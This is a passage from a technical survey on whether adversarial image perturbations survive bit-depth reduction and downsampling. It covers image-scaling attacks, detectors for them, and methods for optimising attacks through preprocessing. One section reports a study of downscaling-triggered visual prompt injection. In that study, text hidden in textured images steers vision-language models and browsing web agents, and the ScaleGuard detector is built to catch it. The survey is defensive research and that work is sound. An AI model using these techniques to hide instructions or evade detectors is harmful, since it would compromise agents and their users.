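Quantisation preserves the average change, which explains how such a faint attack can survive. But this is true of every dense attack on photographs, so it can't explain why their results differed so much. BIM and the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack aimed at the next label both changed at least 85% of the pixels. Their L2 norms were 1.406 and 1.312, and their largest changes were 0.004 and 0.006. Yet quantising to 4 bits restored 4% of the BIM images and 66% of the Carlini-Wagner images, a gap too wide for density or size to explain.

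Overshoot might explain the difference between BIM and the L-infinity attack. BIM succeeds with any wrong label and keeps increasing the model's error after reaching one, so much of its perturbation may lie past the nearest decision boundary. The L-infinity attack has to reach one particular label, which is usually further away, and it keeps lowering its limit on the change to each pixel until it can no longer succeed. It may therefore need nearly all of its perturbation to cross the boundary into that label's region.

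DeepFool, which is untargeted, produced perturbations averaging 0.726, compared with 0.666 for the L2 attack on the next label. The shortest untargeted perturbation can't be longer than the shortest targeted one, because any image that receives a chosen wrong label is also an untargeted success. Unless the difference reflects the slightly different sets of images on which the two attacks succeeded, DeepFool must have gone well past the nearest boundary. Quantising to 4 bits restored fewer of DeepFool's images (44%, against 84% for the L2 attack), as overshoot would predict.

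The JSMA results on CIFAR-10 also fit the pattern that images misclassified with low confidence are easier to restore. JSMA stops once it reaches the target label, and the model's mean confidence on its images was only about 40%. Reducing colour depth to 5 bits restored the correct label for 17% to 21% of these images, but for none of the images from the L0 attack, on which the model was 98% confident. Both attacks are sparse, and JSMA's perturbations were more than twice as large in L2 norm.

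However, confidence in the wrong label is a poor measure of overshoot. FGSM produced the lowest confidence on ImageNet, 64%, but was among the hardest attacks to undo. The other 999 labels share the remaining 36%, so the correct one can have anything from almost none of it to all of it. FGSM lowers the correct label's score without targeting a specific replacement, so that score may fall below many others. A targeted attack raises one label's score and can leave the correct label in second place, where a small disturbance can return it to first.

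### Why a sparse attack can fail at 4 bits

The L0 result needs a separate explanation, because quantisation hardly alters large changes. But it also rounds all the pixels that the attacker left alone. At 4 bits, this rounding error has an L2 norm of about 7.5 on a 224 × 224 colour image, slightly more than the attack's 6.8. On a CIFAR-10 image it is only 1.07, compared with 2.1 for the attack. The table compares the two norms for every case that Xu and colleagues tested.

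| Dataset and bit depth | Rounding error, L2 | Ratio to attack, next label | Restored | Ratio to attack, least likely label | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 bits | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0% | 0.20 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 1.07 | 0.51 | 7% | 0.42 | 10% |
| ImageNet, 5 bits | 3.61 | 0.53 | 7% | 0.40 | 18% |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | 7.47 | 1.09 | 38% | 0.82 | 67% |

The share restored follows the ratio closely for the next label, even across two datasets and two networks, and roughly for the least likely label. The sparse attack seems to fail on ImageNet because rounding error adds up over a larger image. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the norm of the rounding error grows by a factor of 7, but the norm of the L0 attack on the next label grows by a factor of only 3.2.

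The table suggests that the survival rate of sparse attacks on small images is a poor guide to survival on photographs, even at the same bit depth. Eight cases are too few to establish a general link between the ratio and recovery, and the ratio doesn't predict recovery consistently across attacks. For BIM on ImageNet at 4 bits, the ratio is 5.3, yet only 4% of the images recovered.

### Using the filters to detect attacks

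Xu and colleagues proposed these filters as parts of an attack detector, not as defences on their own. The detector runs the model on both the original image and filtered versions of it, and flags the image if the output probabilities differ too much. For each filter, it adds up the absolute changes in probability, which gives a score from 0 to 2, and it uses the highest score from several filters. The team set the threshold so that the detector flagged no more than about 5% of ordinary images.

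The best combinations detected 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. The attacks that survived filtering also escaped detection most often. On ImageNet, the detector caught at least 98% of the L0 images but only 64% of the BIM images and 43% of the FGSM images. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21% of the FGSM images.

The detection tests also cover more bit depths than the accuracy tests. The percentages below are detection rates for ImageNet attacks aimed at the next label, with bit-depth reduction as the only filter.

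| Attack | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 96% | 92% | 79% | 17% | 6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 47% | 73% | 84% | 22% | 0% |

The L0 rate first rises as the steps get coarser, which fits the growing rounding error. It then collapses at 1 and 2 bits, but this doesn't mean that the attacks survived. Reducing ordinary photographs to 1 bit also changes the model's output so much that the threshold had to be 1.99 out of a possible 2, which almost nothing can exceed.

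### Newer tests at reduced bit depth

More recent work has tested dense attacks on newer models, though usually as a side experiment. *AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) built a perturbation from up to 1,000 tiny steps, using the mathematics of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Against ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 99.7% of images after rounding to 8 bits, with an average L2 norm of 1.06 on 224 × 224 photographs. That norm lies between those of BIM and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, two dense attacks that fared very differently in 2017.

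Li and colleagues reduced attacked images to several lower bit depths and report that AdvAD did better than other faint attacks at most of them. They suggest that its perturbation is harder to remove because it covers the image more evenly. That is plausible, but the attacks also had different search methods and stopping rules, which may help explain the result.

An extreme version of the attack, AdvAD-X, makes such faint changes that saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase most of the perturbation. Its average L2 norm against ResNet-50 was 0.34, or about a fifth of a colour level per value. Li and colleagues therefore evaluated it by feeding floating-point numbers directly to the model.

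Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, tested stronger dense perturbations, with a limit of 10/255, on models that outline objects in a picture or draw boxes around them. Their attacks average the gradient over many randomly transformed copies of the image, and they improved these attacks by transforming the correct answers in the same way. The table shows two of the improved attacks, SIA and BSR. Each score is an average over nine or ten models, most of which the attacker hadn't used to compute the perturbation. A lower score means a more successful attack.

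| Task | Unattacked | SIA, no filter | SIA, 6 bits | BSR, no filter | BSR, 6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining, street scenes | 66.20 | 6.61 | 6.63 | 10.14 | 10.17 |
| Outlining, medical images | 82.07 | 27.71 | 27.70 | 30.14 | 30.13 |
| Detecting objects | 40.15 | 2.85 | 2.87 | 5.60 | 5.63 |

Reducing the images to 6 bits made practically no difference. Mild JPEG compression (quality 90) helped only slightly more, raising the SIA score on street scenes from 6.61 to 7.60.

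This was an easy test for the attacker, however. At 6 bits the steps are about 4 colour levels apart, so a change of 10 levels spans two and a half steps and rounding can't remove it. The result confirms the calculation for changes larger than a step, on models much newer than those of 2017. It doesn't show how the same attacks would do at 4 or 3 bits, where the step is larger than the perturbation.

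### A dense attack under downsampling

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) tested downsampling itself, unlike the smoothing studies above. They computed DeepFool perturbations for 2,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs against AlexNet, an early image classifier with an input size of 227 × 227. They then shrank the attacked images with bicubic resizing, enlarged them back to 227 × 227, and gave them to the same network.

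They also repeated the test with each perturbation multiplied by a constant before resizing. The "norm kept" column below is the average L2 norm of the original-strength perturbation after down-up resizing, as a share of its norm before. The last five columns give the fooling rate, the percentage of images whose label changed.

| Shrunk to | k | Clean accuracy | Norm kept | Fooled, × 1 | × 2 | × 3 | × 5 | × 10 |
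|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no resizing) | 1 | 57.8% | 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 1.14 | 55.8% | 83% | 33 | 77 | 89 | 94 | 98 |
| 150 | 1.51 | 53.5% | 73% | 36 | 58 | 78 | 89 | 96 |
| 120 | 1.89 | 51.8% | 66% | 36 | 50 | 66 | 83 | 93 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 48.1% | 59% | 42 | 49 | 60 | 75 | 88 |

Shrinking the image by 12% in each dimension left 83% of the perturbation's length, yet two thirds of the DeepFool attacks failed. DeepFool is designed to cross the decision boundary by a tiny margin, so losing a little of the perturbation can make the attack fail. Doubling the perturbation raised the fooling rate at this image size from 33% to 77%.

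The fooling rate at the original strength rises from 33% to 42% as the images get smaller, even though less of the perturbation remains. The attack isn't getting stronger, but Jetley and colleagues count any change of label, including those caused by resizing alone. Clean accuracy falls by nearly 10 percentage points as images shrink from 227 to 100 pixels, so resizing must have changed the label of at least that share of unperturbed images. The survival rate, which excludes such images, would be lower than the fooling rate.

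The doubled perturbations give a rough estimate of how much of the attack's effect remained after resizing. If a model's scores change in proportion to the perturbation, doubling an attack that only just worked makes it about twice as strong as it needs to be, an overshoot of about 1. At 100 pixels, about half of the doubled attacks still fooled the network, so for a typical image around half of the attack's effect remained, relative to the resized clean image's margin. That is close to the 59% of the perturbation's norm that survived, although some label changes came from resizing alone.

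These perturbations were also very faint. Their average norm of 63.96 on the 0 to 255 scale, spread over the 154,587 values of an image, is about 0.16 colour levels per value. Rounding to 8 bits would have erased most of that, so the test presumably used floating-point images. The attack in the original-strength column would therefore often fail if saved as an ordinary image file, even without resizing. Multiplying the perturbations by ten raises the typical change to only 1.6 levels and the norm to about 2.4% of the image's.

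### A sparse attack under downsampling

*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) tests sparse changes on current models. Unlike the usual attack, this one starts from a blank white canvas instead of a photograph, and the model is a vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers so that software can compare it with other images or with captions. The attacker wants the nearly blank canvas to match a chosen target better than it matches 999 alternatives.

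SPOOK picks a colour value in the image at random, replaces it with a random number, and keeps the replacement only if the image becomes more similar to the target. After 50,000 attempts, it had changed roughly 0.3% of the 150,528 colour values for OpenCLIP, an encoder that compares images with text, and 0.6% for DINOv3, which compares images with each other. To people, the resulting images look like white squares with a few coloured dots.

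Gupta and colleagues then shrank some of the finished images from 224 to 112 pixels and enlarged them again, using 64 targets per setting. "First place" means the intended target ranked above all others.

| Encoder and targets | First place, before | First place, after | Top five, before | Top five, after | Median rank, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, ImageNet labels | 93.8% | 14.1% | 98.4% | 23.4% | 21 |
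| OpenCLIP, Flickr30k captions | 82.8% | 1.6% | 95.3% | 7.8% | 92 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet classes | 82.8% | 9.4% | 93.8% | 26.6% | 79 |

The survival rates are at most 15%, 2% and 11%, assuming that every image that ranked first after resizing had also done so before. The samples are small; 14.1%, for example, is nine of 64 images. Random dots would rank first about 0.1% of the time, so some of the effect remained after resizing.

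A blank canvas looks the same after resizing, so the whole loss must come from the dots. For the ImageNet labels, the average similarity was 0.176 for an empty canvas, 0.336 with the dots and 0.215 after resizing, so about 24% of the gain from the dots survived. The same calculation gives 22% for the captions and 16% for DINOv3. These shares are approximate because the empty-canvas averages cover all 1,000 targets. Area averaging at k = 2 leaves a quarter of an isolated change, which is roughly in line with these shares. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the paper doesn't name the resizing filter and an encoder needn't respond in proportion to the size of a dot.

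The white background also matters, because the attack almost never worked when Gupta and colleagues started from random noise instead. In a photograph, the rest of the picture would affect the encoder's output along with the dots. The resizing results therefore show that sparse changes can be fragile on recent encoders, but not how often they would survive in photographs.

We also cannot compare them with the DeepFool results to decide which kind of perturbation survives downsampling better, because the goals, models, starting images and stopping rules all differ. None of the studies in this section runs sparse and dense attacks on the same photographs while varying both the downsampling factor and the bit depth, so most of the results table from the previous section remains empty.

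### One-pixel attacks and neighbouring pixels

The one-pixel attack is the extreme case of a sparse perturbation. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2020) ran it 1,000 times against a ResNet on the small images of CIFAR-10, counting only images that the network had classified correctly beforehand, and 318 of the attacks succeeded. Successful changes tended to lie near the centre of the image.

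Vargas and Su also tested whether the exact position of the changed pixel matters. For each successful attack on a set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, they made the same colour change at a different pixel of the original image. The change often fooled the network at one of the eight neighbouring pixels, with similar success rates for quite different networks, but rarely did at a random position. They attribute this to receptive fields, the small regions of the image that each unit in a convolutional network combines. Neighbouring pixels belong to many of the same regions, so changing either one can have a similar effect later in the network.

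Resizing often moves a change slightly or spreads it over adjacent pixels, and the finding suggests that this alone won't always undo the attack. For example, area averaging followed by enlargement at k = 2 replaces one change of M with four adjacent changes of M/4. If the network weighted all four positions equally and responded in proportion to the size of each change, the total effect would stay the same.

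The experiment that moved a one-pixel change to a neighbouring pixel doesn't test whether the change would survive downsampling, because the change kept its full strength and the image kept all its pixels. A quarter of the change at each of four pixels may have much less effect than the whole change at one. SPOOK's dots lost about three quarters or more of their effect at the same downsampling factor. With nearest-neighbour sampling, sensitive neighbouring pixels don't help if the software skips the one altered pixel.

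## Check for images built to change when they are downsampled

The test procedure described earlier keeps only images that already fool the model at full size, so it would miss an image that becomes misleading only when software shrinks it. Image-scaling attacks produce such images, in which the model receives a different picture from the one a person sees on opening the file.

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) first described the attack. One of its images, 224 × 672 pixels, looks like sheep. When the machine-learning framework Caffe resized it to the 224 × 224 pixels its classifier expected, it became a picture of a wolf, and the classifier labelled it "white wolf".

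The attack works because some resizers use only a small share of the original pixels. If nearest-neighbour sampling shrinks a 4 × 4 image to 2 × 2, four pixels determine the result and the other twelve have no effect. The attacker stores the hidden picture in those four pixels and leaves the visible picture in the rest. The sheep image shrank along only one axis, by a factor of 3. Caffe's default was bilinear resizing, which acts like nearest-neighbour sampling at odd factors, so a third of the pixels probably contained the hidden wolf picture.

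### How much of the large image has to change

Suppose software shrinks an image from 2000 × 2000 to 299 × 299 pixels, a scaling factor k of about 6.7. Nearest-neighbour sampling reads 89,401 of the 4,000,000 original pixels, or 2.2%. Bilinear resizing without anti-aliasing reads at most four times as many, or 357,604 (8.9%). In general, according to Quiring and colleagues, a resizer whose filter is w pixels wide along each axis reads at most (w/k)² of the image. An attacker who can choose the image's dimensions can therefore reduce this share by uploading a larger image.

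Let S be the picture that people should see, T the small picture that the model should receive, and Δ the change to S. The attacker then solves

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

with every value of S + Δ inside the valid range. Here ε limits the error in the small picture, not the size of the perturbation. Resizing is linear, so this is a quadratic programme, a standard kind of problem for which reliable solvers exist. Lohn used a simpler method against bilinear resizing and copied each value of the small picture into all four pixels that the resizer would read.

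Let w_j be the weights of the old pixels that determine a single new pixel, and let t be the amount by which the new pixel must change. If neighbouring filter windows don't overlap and no value leaves its range, the smallest overall change alters old pixel j by t·w_j / Σw_j², and its squared length is t² / Σw_j². There are k² old pixels for each new one, so the root-mean-square change per pixel in the large image is t / (k√Σw_j²).

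The table uses t = 0.37, a typical difference between unrelated photographs that we can infer from Quiring and colleagues' tests. The bicubic row uses the standard weights given earlier.

| Resizing method | Typical change to the large image | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | t/k | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Bilinear, no anti-aliasing | 2t/k | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Bicubic, no anti-aliasing | 1.56t/k | 0.14 | 0.07 |
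| Area averaging | t | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With area averaging, the attacker has to change the large picture as much as the small one, so the hidden picture is visible. Bicubic resizing reads four times as many pixels as bilinear, but an attacker can control its output with a smaller change because it gives the middle pixels more weight. The number of pixels a resizer reads is therefore only a rough guide to its safety. This calculation doesn't support Xiao and colleagues' suggestion that bicubic resizing is more robust.

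### How this differs from a sparse adversarial example

The altered pixels are a small share of the image but still numerous. In the 2000-pixel example, the attacker changes up to 357,604 pixels, whereas Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on a 299 × 299 input changed an average of 48 to get any wrong label.

The attacker also needs no gradients or outputs from the classifier and can choose any picture as T. Even a model that resisted every adversarial example would still output "wolf", because its input is a picture of a wolf. The attacker does need to know the resizing method and the output size, but Quiring and colleagues point out that common software offers few options, so a handful of attempts may be enough to find the right combination.

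The hidden picture usually doesn't appear if the attacker guesses the wrong downsampled size. Lohn hid a shark and a boat in one large photograph of a sloth. The shark appeared at 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of Inception v3, and the boat at 224 × 224, the input size of VGG16. At most sizes in between, the image still looked like a sloth.

### Which resizers let the change stay hidden

Quiring and colleagues found that the attack works because the resizer takes large steps between sampling points and uses a narrow filter, so it skips the pixels in between. They describe the attack as targeted aliasing because the attacker adds fine detail that exactly matches the sampling pattern.

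The test used 600 pairs of ImageNet photographs, downsampling factors from 2 to 10, and the VGG19 classifier. After resizing, the attack produced the target's label in essentially every case for all the tested methods in OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow, except Pillow's bilinear resizing, where it worked 87% of the time.

Hiding the change from viewers was harder. The team showed attacked images to 36 people and counted an attack as hidden only if the viewer named the original subject and not the target. Against OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attacks stayed hidden once the scaling factor exceeded 5. Against Pillow's bilinear and bicubic resizing, which widen their filters as the image shrinks, viewers always noticed the target. Pillow's nearest-neighbour option remained vulnerable.

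The team then tried to adapt the attack to the stronger resizers. For Pillow, they let the solver change two pixels freely and all others by at most 10 levels. The success rate fell to zero for bilinear resizing and to 0.83% (one image in 120) for bicubic.

One attack on area averaging spread the change over each block, and another pushed as few pixels as possible to black or white. Both always produced the target's label, but left the target visible in every image. The second typically had to change about half of all pixels, since raising the mean of a uniform block from 0.3 to 0.6, for example, means turning 43% of its pixels white. Choosing an original that already resembled the target helped a little, but viewers could still see the target.

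### Anti-aliasing, and repairing the pixels that matter

Lohn measured how much anti-aliasing helps. He scaled 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 2000 × 2000 pixels, hid a different 299 × 299 photograph in each, and resized the results with TensorFlow. The table shows how often each classifier's top prediction matched the visible photograph or the hidden one.

| Images and resizing | Inception v3: visible | Inception v3: hidden | VGG16: visible | VGG16: hidden |
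|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, default | 86.9% | 0.2% | 71.3% | 0.1% |
| Attacked, default | 0.2% | 86.6% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Unaltered, anti-aliased | 85.0% | 0.2% | 69.0% | 0.1% |
| Attacked, anti-aliased | 82.1% | 0.3% | 67.7% | 0.1% |

Inception v3 recognised the hidden photographs as well as ordinary ones when the images were downsampled without anti-aliasing, but almost never recognised them with it. VGG16 uses a different input size, so downsampling never reproduced the hidden picture properly, but the model's accuracy on the visible picture still halved. A scaling attack built for the wrong input size can therefore still cause errors, though the attacker can't choose which ones.

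Anti-aliasing lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about two percentage points, and Lohn warns that it can be orders of magnitude slower for large files. It also leaves traces of the attack. At k = 6.7, the altered pixels make up nearly 9% of the large image, so the averaged image is roughly 9% hidden picture and 91% visible picture. This is consistent with the small remaining gap between 85.0% and 82.1%.

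Quiring and colleagues remove these traces by repairing the vulnerable pixels before resizing. A defender who knows the resizer can tell which pixels it will read. Their filter replaces each of these pixels with the median of a surrounding window 2k pixels wide, excluding from the median any other pixels that the resizer reads. A faster version picks a random pixel from the window instead.

Both filters stopped every attack in the test. The median filter restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of attacked images and preserved it for at least 98.9% of unaltered ones. For the random filter, both figures were between 88% and 98%. An attacker who knows about the median filter must also change the surrounding pixels. The filter kept working until the attacker could change about 40% of each window, and even changing 20% left clear marks on the image.

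### Detecting an attacked image

Prevention doesn't reveal whether someone has tampered with a file, which matters when checking a dataset. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) compared two kinds of check in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*.

One kind of check examines the image's spatial frequency spectrum. The altered pixels lie at regular intervals, so they add spikes to the spectrum at multiples of the output size. For an image that shrinks from 2000 to 299 pixels, the spikes appear at 299, 598 and 897 cycles per image width. The "peak spectrum" check measures how strong the spectrum is around these expected positions, and "peak distance" measures how close the nearby maxima are to them. An older method counted spikes anywhere in the spectrum and did no better than chance, because ordinary photographs can also have spikes.

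The other kind of check examines the pixels directly. A defender can compare the image with a copy that has been downsampled and then upsampled to its original size, or repair the vulnerable pixels with the median filter and see how much the image changes.

For each resizing method, the team used 585 attacked and 585 ordinary images. They used half of these to set thresholds that would flag about 1% of ordinary images. The table shows average accuracy, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. In the overlay test, the attacker blended in the hidden picture at only 30% strength. In the patch test, the attacker hid only a small black box, the kind of pattern used to plant a backdoor that makes a model misbehave whenever the pattern appears.

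| Check | Whole picture | Overlay | Small patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Median repair and comparison | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| Down-up resizing and comparison of brightness histograms | 98.9% | 92.5% | 50.4% |

Comparing the repaired and original images patch by patch raised accuracy on small patches to about 76%. Half of the test images were harmless, so these accuracies are higher than the share of attacks caught. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, an accuracy of 89.8% means the check caught about 81% of attacks, and 76% means it caught just over half.

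Quiring and colleagues also report that the ranking reverses when the attacker knows about the checks. The frequency checks then fail, while the pixel-based ones still work. They recommend using both kinds.

### Dense perturbations with a different effect at each size

The effect of a dense perturbation can also depend on resolution. In *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, Tan, Cai and Asif (2024) computed single perturbations that change a classifier's prediction depending on how the image is resized, with no value changed by more than 8/255. They used PGD on the sum of the model's errors at several sizes, each with a different target label. An attacker can choose the correct label as the target for one size, so that the image seems harmless until someone resizes it.

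Tan and colleagues tested 1,000 images of 224 × 224 pixels, with three random target labels per image. The attack had to work over a range of scales around each chosen size.

| Scale | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | ViT-L-32 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 95.8% | 87.2% | 61.9% | 61.0% | 99.7% |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 83.1% | 68.4% | 100% |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 80.3% | 68.7% | 100% |

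Success was lowest at around half size for all five models, as expected if downsampling removes part of the perturbation. The attack probably works partly because a dense perturbation can combine slow and fast waves, and halving the image size leaves mostly the slow ones. The model also processes a smaller image differently, so the same pattern can have a different effect.

Unlike a scaling attack, this attack needs a classifier to compute the perturbation, and the figures above are for attacks on that same classifier. Tan and colleagues report that the perturbations also work on other models. Passing the checks for image-scaling attacks is weak evidence that an image is clean, because this perturbation doesn't have to follow the resizer's sampling grid. A tester can instead compare the labels the model gives the image at several sizes.

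### Pictures with different coarse and fine content

Anti-aliasing doesn't help if the hidden picture consists of coarse shapes, because good downsampling preserves them. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution Attack*, used an image generator to make pictures that show one thing at 512 × 512 pixels and another at 64 × 64 (k = 8). In one example, a guitar turns into a dog. The generator takes the coarse structure from one description and the fine detail from another. There is no perturbation to measure because the result is a new image rather than an altered photograph.

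ResNet-50 gave the intended label to 68.5% of the large images and 71.8% of the small ones. For Inception v3 the figures were 76.7% and 43.3%. The paper also reports a combined success rate of 71.4% for ResNet-50, defined as the share of images that got both intended labels. That can't be right, because only 68.5% got the intended label at the large size. The 71.4% is probably the share of those images that also got the second intended label after shrinking. If so, the attack succeeded at both sizes for about half of all images.

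Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, applied the idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their generated scenes of foliage, fabric and similar textures contain a written instruction. They count an attack as successful if the model reports the text after downsampling but not at 512 × 512 pixels. The criterion doesn't require that people overlook the text.

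The team tested 300 images on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash.

| Size after downsampling | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

Success falls by 41 points between 64 and 128 pixels. Zhao and colleagues call the 64-pixel setting a stress test and don't claim that real systems shrink images that far. At 224 or 336 pixels, the input sizes of many vision models, success did not exceed 10.7% for any model.

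Web agents, which operate a browser for a user, also rarely obeyed the instruction after reading it. In one test, the images increased how often Gemini-3-Flash noticed the instruction from 37% to 68% of runs, but harmful actions rose only from 2.3% to 4.0%. For GPT-4o, harmful actions rose from 1.7% to 3.7%.

In a separate test on a smaller Qwen model, the attack succeeded on 68 of 100 images without a defence. Area averaging, a median filter and a Gaussian blur each reduced that to 67. These defences remove fine detail, which the hidden text doesn't depend on.

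Comparing versions of an image at different sizes worked better. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, ScaleGuard, that looks for text in nine small versions of an image and rejects the image if that text is missing from the large version. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 attacked images and rejected none of 70 clean ones. After the team adapted the attack to the detector, ScaleGuard still cut the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 new images.

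The absolute rates depend heavily on the rule for deciding whether a model has read the text. Under a stricter rule, the first pair of figures becomes 15.7% and 5.7%. There were no false alarms in 70 images, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%.

### Different images that become identical

Downsampling can also hide a difference that people see clearly. Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed pairs of images that have different correct answers but become bit-for-bit identical when downsampled. In one pair, one image contains three marks and the other two, but no model can tell them apart after they are resized by a factor of 2. This is the reverse of a scaling attack, which changes the small image while keeping the large one looking the same.

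The method adds one of the exactly cancelling patterns described earlier, which is possible only if no change in the pattern exceeds 255 levels. For bicubic resizing, a pattern whose largest change is 3 levels is enough at a factor of 2, but at a factor of 1.5 the largest change must exceed five billion.

Of the 20 bicubic configurations examined, the construction worked for the 17 with whole-number factors and was impossible for the other three. In tests on three vision-language systems, all 45 constructed pairs became identical, and none of the 147 control pairs did.

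Area averaging protects against scaling attacks, but an attacker can still build an image that changes when it is downsampled this way, because opposite pixel changes within a block cancel out. The defender can instead resize the image by a different factor, preferably not a whole number, and see whether the model's answer changes.

Such collisions are unlikely to happen by accident. Natural images are rarely an exact multiple of the model's input size, so Cakiroglu and colleagues first had to resize the 200 benchmark images they used as backgrounds. They managed to build identical pairs from 48 of them, and the added marks were clearly legible in only eight of those.

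## Repeat the test with an attacker who knows the preprocessing

Survival rates for ordinary sparse and dense attacks measure how often existing adversarial images still fool the model after software shrinks them or reduces their colours. They are poor evidence of security, because an attacker who knows the preprocessing can compute a new perturbation against the preprocessing and the model together. Even if one perturbation fails, many others remain, and the original search did not select for those that survive preprocessing.

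Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference whose inventors claimed they would withstand a fully informed attacker. Seven relied mainly on making the model's gradients useless for finding adversarial perturbations, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially. Two of the broken defences were said to work on ImageNet, and both alter the image before classification: the set of transformations from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* and the random resizing from *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. Accuracy fell to 0% for both. For the first, a root-mean-square change of 0.005, or about 1.3 colour levels, was enough.

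To simulate an informed attacker, the tester recomputes each attack for every combination of k and b with the preprocessing in place, then runs the saved 8-bit file through the real software. The survival rate is no longer useful, because each attack is already optimised against the preprocessed image. The tester can instead compare the smallest successful perturbation with and without preprocessing, or the model's accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit.

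### Optimise through resizing

Linear resizing has an exact gradient. If w_ij is again the weight of old pixel j in new pixel i, and g_i is the gradient of the model's error with respect to new pixel i, then the gradient with respect to old pixel j is Σᵢ w_ij g_i.

Under area averaging, all k² pixels in a block get the same gradient, g_i/k². An attack such as BIM, which uses only the gradient's sign, moves them all in the same direction, producing a dense perturbation that fully survives the averaging. Under nearest-neighbour sampling, only the copied pixel has a nonzero gradient, so BIM alters one pixel in k² and the perturbation is fairly sparse.

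Attackers can also perturb the small image first, then use a formula to find the smallest change to the large image that produces the same small image after downsampling, as Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) show in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. For area averaging, the attacker copies each change in the small image to all k² pixels of the matching block, which multiplies the L2 norm by k. For nearest-neighbour sampling, the attacker changes only the pixels that the downsampler copies, and the norm stays the same. The formula doesn't account for the pixel range or the 256 levels, so the attacker still has to check the saved file.

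Sitawarin and colleagues studied attackers who see only the label a system returns. Such an attacker can succeed by querying the whole system without knowing about the preprocessing, but needs a larger perturbation. Against a ResNet-18 on its own, the HopSkipJump attack needed perturbations with an average L2 norm of 3.6 to get any wrong label. When the system first shrank images from 1024 to 224 pixels by nearest-neighbour sampling, the same attack needed an average of 16.5.

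That is 4.6 times as much, which equals k. This ratio is expected if the attack spreads its changes evenly over all pixels, because the resizer reads only one in k² of them and the rest of the perturbation has no effect. Sitawarin and colleagues report that attacks that take the preprocessing into account do about as well as attacks on the model alone. Uninformed attacks still did worse, even with more queries and careful tuning.

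An attacker needs one more step when the software resizes images randomly. Athalye and colleagues compute the gradient for several randomly chosen transformations and use the average to update the perturbation. The perturbation then has to work at most of the sizes the software might choose.

### Optimise through rounding

Rounding has no useful gradient, because a small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged. A simple workaround is to round the image when computing the model's output (the forward pass), but to compute the gradient (the backward pass) as if rounding returned its input unchanged.

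Suppose an attack brightens a black MNIST pixel by 0.06 per step, and the preprocessing reduces the image to 1 bit. After eight steps the pixel is at 0.48 and still rounds to black. If every other pixel also rounds to its original value, the model receives the same image and produces the same gradient at every step, so the attack keeps brightening the pixel. The ninth step takes it to 0.54, which rounds to white.

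The approximation is reasonable for photographs because quantisation preserves small changes on average, as calculated earlier, so its average slope is 1. Individual steps can still be wrong, and Athalye and colleagues found that the attack often needs more steps. They also warn against removing the non-differentiable operation from the forward pass, which made the attack either useless or many times less effective against the defences where they tried it.

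The approximation becomes less reliable at very low bit depths. *IDF++* (2020), a study of neural networks for lossless compression, compared gradients computed this way with the measured effect of small finite changes. The two always agreed to some degree for 8-bit data, but at 1 bit the correlation fell to zero or below. The study used different networks for a different task, but its results suggest that a failed attack at 1 bit is weak evidence that no successful attack exists.

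Chen and colleagues used a smoother substitute in the backward pass. It replaces each value x with a weighted average of all the levels c_t, in which nearer levels count for more:

g(x) = Σ c_t e^(−α|x − c_t|) / Σ e^(−α|x − c_t|)

As α grows, this function approaches ordinary rounding. With two levels and α = 10, the setting used for MNIST, its slope is 5 at the midpoint and about 0.0009 at pure black. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so even the smaller slope gives it a direction.

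An attacker who knows the quantisation levels can also exploit them. At 4 bits, about one pixel value in 17 lies right next to the midpoint that the attacker wants to cross, and changing it by 1 on the 0–255 scale changes the model's input by 17. In the simplified case where the model responds like a weighted sum with equally large weights, changing only these pixels has the same effect as changing every pixel by 1 without quantisation, but the L2 norm of the change to the file falls from 0.88 to 0.21.

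Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack has failed because of poor gradients rather than a robust model:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
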